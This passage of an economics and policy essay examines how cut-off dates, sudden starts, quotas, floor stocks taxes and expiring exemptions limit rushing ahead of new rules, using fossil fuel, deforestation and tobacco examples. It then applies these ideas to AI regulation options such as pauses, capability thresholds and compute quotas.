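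Suppose that fuel sells for $70 a barrel and each barrel burned does $10 of harm to a group of countries that care about the climate (invented numbers). A foreign barrel that costs $66 to extract earns its owner $4. The group can pay the owner $5 for it, leave it in the ground and come out $5 ahead. The same reasoning applies to every barrel that costs between $60 and $70 to extract.

Harstad wrote about leakage between countries. When the countries in a climate agreement produce less fuel, the price normally rises and owners elsewhere open costlier deposits. If the countries in the agreement already own those deposits, they can cut their output without others making up for it. In his model, once countries have made all the trades that benefit both sides, the outcome is as good as if every country had joined the agreement.

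Buying deposits can also delay extraction. Take the version of the two-period market with 80 units of free oil and plentiful oil that costs 60 a unit, where sales were 60 units early and 40 late. If somebody bought all the costly oil and never used it, the owners of the free oil would face less competition in period two. The later price would be 20 + *q*, where *q* is early sales, and the condition becomes

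20 + q = 1.5 × (100 − q)

Owners would then sell 52 units early and 28 late. A tax of 20 in period two also reduced total sales to 80, but it left early sales at 60. Buying the costly deposits lowers early sales because it makes the remaining oil more valuable later, which gives owners a reason to hold it back.

Buying up the costly oil is difficult because it raises the later price from 60 to 72. An owner who refused to sell his deposit could then earn 12 a unit, so every owner would want to be the last to sell. The buyer would also have to buy all the costly oil, since any left over would pull the later price back down. That is a serious problem for coal, the fuel most like costly oil.

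Conservation groups have made comparable deals. Harstad describes how in 1987 Conservation International and the Frank Weeden Foundation bought $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt for $100,000, and in return Bolivia agreed to protect nearly four million acres of forest and grassland. The best-known attempt for oil is the Yasuní-ITT plan, in which Ecuador offered to leave a large field untouched if others paid it part of the oil's value. In Mongabay's *Want to stop climate change?* (2012), Harstad said that his results had strengthened his belief in such projects. President Rafael Correa abandoned the plan a year later, after donors had paid only a small fraction of the $3.6 billion he wanted, and drilling began in 2016.

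### Cut-off dates in the past

People who rush usually want to act before a cut-off date. If the date has already passed when they hear about the rule, they have no reason to hurry.

The European Union's 2023 law against deforestation works this way. It bans certain goods, such as cocoa and soya, if producing them contributed to deforestation after 31 December 2020 (Bruegel, 2024). That cutoff came after the public consultation closed on 10 December 2020 but before the European Commission adopted its proposal on 17 November 2021, according to a Commission timeline. So a farmer who felled trees in 2022 to get ahead of the law gained no lasting right to sell crops from that land to the EU.

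The law's duties were due to start in December 2024, but lawmakers delayed them by a year to give companies more time, according to the European Parliament's *EU deforestation law* (2024). They later added another year. The cut-off date did not move, so goods produced on land cleared during the delay will still be barred from the European market once the duties start. By contrast, when the EU postponed its AI rules for high-risk systems, it also moved the cut-off date, which widened the exemption.

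A past cutoff date penalizes people who did nothing wrong at the time. A farmer who legally cleared land in the spring of 2021, before the Commission had published its proposal, can't sell what he grows there to Europe. A past date also works only if someone can prove when the activity took place. Bruegel notes that importers under the forest law have to supply the coordinates of the land where each commodity grew. Trade partners have complained about the law.

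### Rules that start without warning

British tobacco companies pay duty when cigarettes leave a registered warehouse, and the removal can be an electronic transaction. *Electronic Removal*, a page in the staff manual of the tax authority HMRC, says that very large quantities can leave in seconds. For that reason, cigarettes removed after 11:59 on the day of a duty increase are taxed at the new rate. Some American export controls also take effect immediately, as the H20 licence requirement did in April 2025.

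But a sudden start helps only if people did not expect the rule. Chinese companies had expected the H20 rule for months and had already placed large orders, so its sudden start only limited how many chips they received.

Frequent surprises can also make people rush constantly. An oil owner who thinks a new restriction could arrive in any year is in the same position as the sheikh who fears a coup. In the two-period market, that fear led to slightly more early extraction than the announced tax of 15. A government with a reputation for surprises could therefore cause more early extraction than one that announces its taxes in advance. American landowners near woodpeckers, who could not know when a bird would arrive, cut their pines early for much the same reason.

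### Quotas and taxes on stocks

Cigarette companies expect duty to rise at most British Budgets, so making a rise take effect suddenly is not enough to stop them from stocking up. HMRC also limits how much they may take out of the warehouses beforehand, a practice it calls anti-forestalling. Under HMRC's *Excise Notice 85c*, which covered the Budget of 30 October 2024, a company could release only 90 percent of its usual daily number of cigarettes from 1 September, and no more than 60 percent of its total allowance in any one month.

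For a company that normally releases a million cigarettes a day, this means a limit of 54 million over the 60 days, with at most 32.4 million in October. It could build up at most about 2.4 million extra cigarettes in that last month, or two and a half days' sales, and only by releasing fewer in September. A company that exceeds its quota pays a penalty of 150 to 200 percent of the duty it avoided.

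According to *Section 56* (2015), the government's explanation of the change, the monthly limit exists because companies had kept within their total under the earlier version but taken much of it out in March, just before the Budget. Producers could raise their refrigerant quotas by making more in the baseline years. HMRC seems to have avoided this flaw, because the 2024 quota depended on sales up to 30 June and HMRC updated the notice on 1 August, when it was too late for companies to raise the average.

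Quotas make it safer to announce a rule long in advance. According to HMRC, the British government announced in its 2024 Budget that tobacco duty would rise by £2.20 per 100 cigarettes on 1 October 2026. HMRC could wait almost two years and then restrict supplies for only the last three months before the rise.

The United States took another approach in 2009, when a law signed on 4 February raised tobacco taxes from 1 April. Shops and wholesalers could stock up in those eight weeks, but they had to pay the difference between the old and new rates on any stock they still held on 1 April. TTB's *Floor Stocks Tax Nets 1.2 Billion Dollars* (2009), a newsletter from the federal bureau that collects tobacco taxes, reports that the bureau had to identify nearly half a million businesses that might owe the tax. Each had to count its stock, though a TTB notice allowed a $500 credit, enough to cover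 the tax on about 800 packs of cigarettes.

Such a tax removes the profit from hoarding without limiting anyone's purchases. It can't be applied to what people have already used, so it would work for chips in a warehouse but not for oil already burned.

### Exemptions that run out

Governments exempt existing products partly to be fair to people who bought or built them under the old rules. The exemption also gives companies a reason to rush, and its value depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a company that borrows at 5 percent a year would have to spend €500,000 to comply with a rule. A permanent exemption saves it the full €500,000, but one that ends after six months only postpones the expense and saves about €12,500 in interest.

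Britain's new duty on vaping liquids has a six-month exemption for older stock. The duty began on 1 October 2026, and shops may sell that stock without duty stamps until 31 March 2027, according to HMRC's *Countdown to Vaping Products Duty and Stamps Scheme*. That is long enough to clear the shelves but too short to make a large stockpile profitable. An exemption that short would turn a power station that takes 30 years to pay for itself into a stranded asset, an investment that loses its value early because a rule changes. Investors who had seen that happen would want a higher return before building anything that a later government might restrict, including wind farms.

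### What notice is good for

Companies need time to comply even with rules meant to prevent a rush. When HMRC proposed setting the tobacco quotas with as little as 60 days' notice, manufacturers replied that this was too short for them to plan their business, according to HMRC's summary of the consultation. HMRC now aims to give 150 days' notice. ACS, which represents British convenience stores, asked whether the quotas still applied after the government cancelled a Budget. It warned that if shops ran short, customers would turn to smugglers.

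Courts also limit how far a rule can reach back. The American constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, but judges are more lenient about taxes. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a tax change that reached back just over a year, partly because Congress had acted promptly to close a loophole. The European deforestation law avoids much of this problem because it bans the later sale of what grew on land cleared in 2021, rather than punishing anyone for the clearing.

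Advance notice of a rule can also reduce harm. In simulations by Bauer's team, investors stopped building coal power stations because they knew a carbon price was coming. If the price had come as a surprise, they could have kept building until it began.

So a government can announce the duties well in advance but give no notice of the cut-off date. Companies then know years ahead what they will have to do, but can't escape it by acting sooner. This suits actions that leave a record, such as clearing a forest or building a factory. It doesn't help with an oil field, because the owner sells early to avoid a future tax, and the government can't collect that tax on oil already sold.

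### Options for AI rules

Very few of these remedies appear in actual AI proposals:

| Option | Who has adopted or proposed it |
| --- | --- |
| Exempt models released before a date | Law in the EU |
| Exempt training that began before a date | Apparently nobody |
| Set either date in the past | Apparently nobody |
| Apply limits when a model reaches a dangerous capability | 16 companies, as a voluntary promise in 2024 |
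| Freeze training while governments negotiate | Commenters on Katja Grace's essay |
| Put outside checks in place before any limit | Dario Amodei, in September 2026 |
| Limit research compute during the notice period | Apparently nobody |

If a rule exempts systems released before a cut-off date, regulators can easily check the release date, but a company can also easily beat the cut-off, since under the EU's rules for high-risk systems one sale is enough. A cut-off based on when training began would be harder to beat at the last minute, because a large run needs thousands of chips. But only the lab knows when training started, and it could begin a small run on a few chips and expand it later. A law could instead count how much of the training computation the lab had finished by the date. If a law followed Amodei's principles and required a risk assessment before every training run and release,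 with no exemption for models already in development, labs would have no cut-off to beat.

Lawmakers could also choose a date in the past, such as the day they published the bill. That would work for a model that customers use through the developer's own computers, because the developer would have to follow the rules to keep selling access. It would be much less effective for a model that anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies.

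A limit tied to what a model can do has no date. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The weakness of such a limit is that it depends on measuring what a model can do, and a lab that wants to continue has a reason not to look too hard for dangerous abilities. It also matters whom the limit stops. If each lab stops when its own model crosses the line, a lab gains nothing by crossing first. But if one lab's crossing stops every lab, the one that crossed stays in front for as long as the freeze lasts. As in the contest between two labs, the prospect of a long freeze would make being in front more valuable, so this kind of rule could start the race it was meant to prevent.

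In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, immediately and for at least six months. Because the pause was meant to start at once, labs had no advance notice that might have caused a rush. But the letter was not binding, and none of the leading labs agreed to stop.

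Treaty talks warn labs of a rule long before it takes effect, and a freeze that starts with the talks would give them less time to rush. American towns do something similar when they stop issuing building permits while they write a new plan. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. It reasoned that without such halts, owners would hurry to build before the plan was ready. The nuclear testing halt of 1958 also began as talks opened, but Eisenhower announced it ten weeks ahead, which gave American laboratories time for a rush of tests. Commenters on Grace's essay suggested a quick freeze on American companies alone. This would leave out Chinese labs until the talks succeeded, so an American government would probably want it to be short.

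Whatever date is chosen, someone has to be able to see what the labs are doing before then. HMRC can set a tobacco quota only because it has a year of records for each company. The nearest American equivalent for AI was President Biden's October 2023 order, which made companies report very large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside the labs could fill part of the gap. If their terms let them see how a lab divides its compute, they might notice it moving chips from customers to research as a deadline approached.

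With such records, a regulator could copy the tobacco quota and, before a pause, limit each lab's research compute to 90 percent of its average over the past year. But if a lab's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, its average over the past year is about 54 percent of what it has now. A lab that had always used the same share of its compute for research would have to cut its research compute by about half on the first day of the notice period. A regulator who wanted only to prevent a rush would have to let the quota grow at the industry's usual pace, or limit the share of compute that goes to research instead of the amount.
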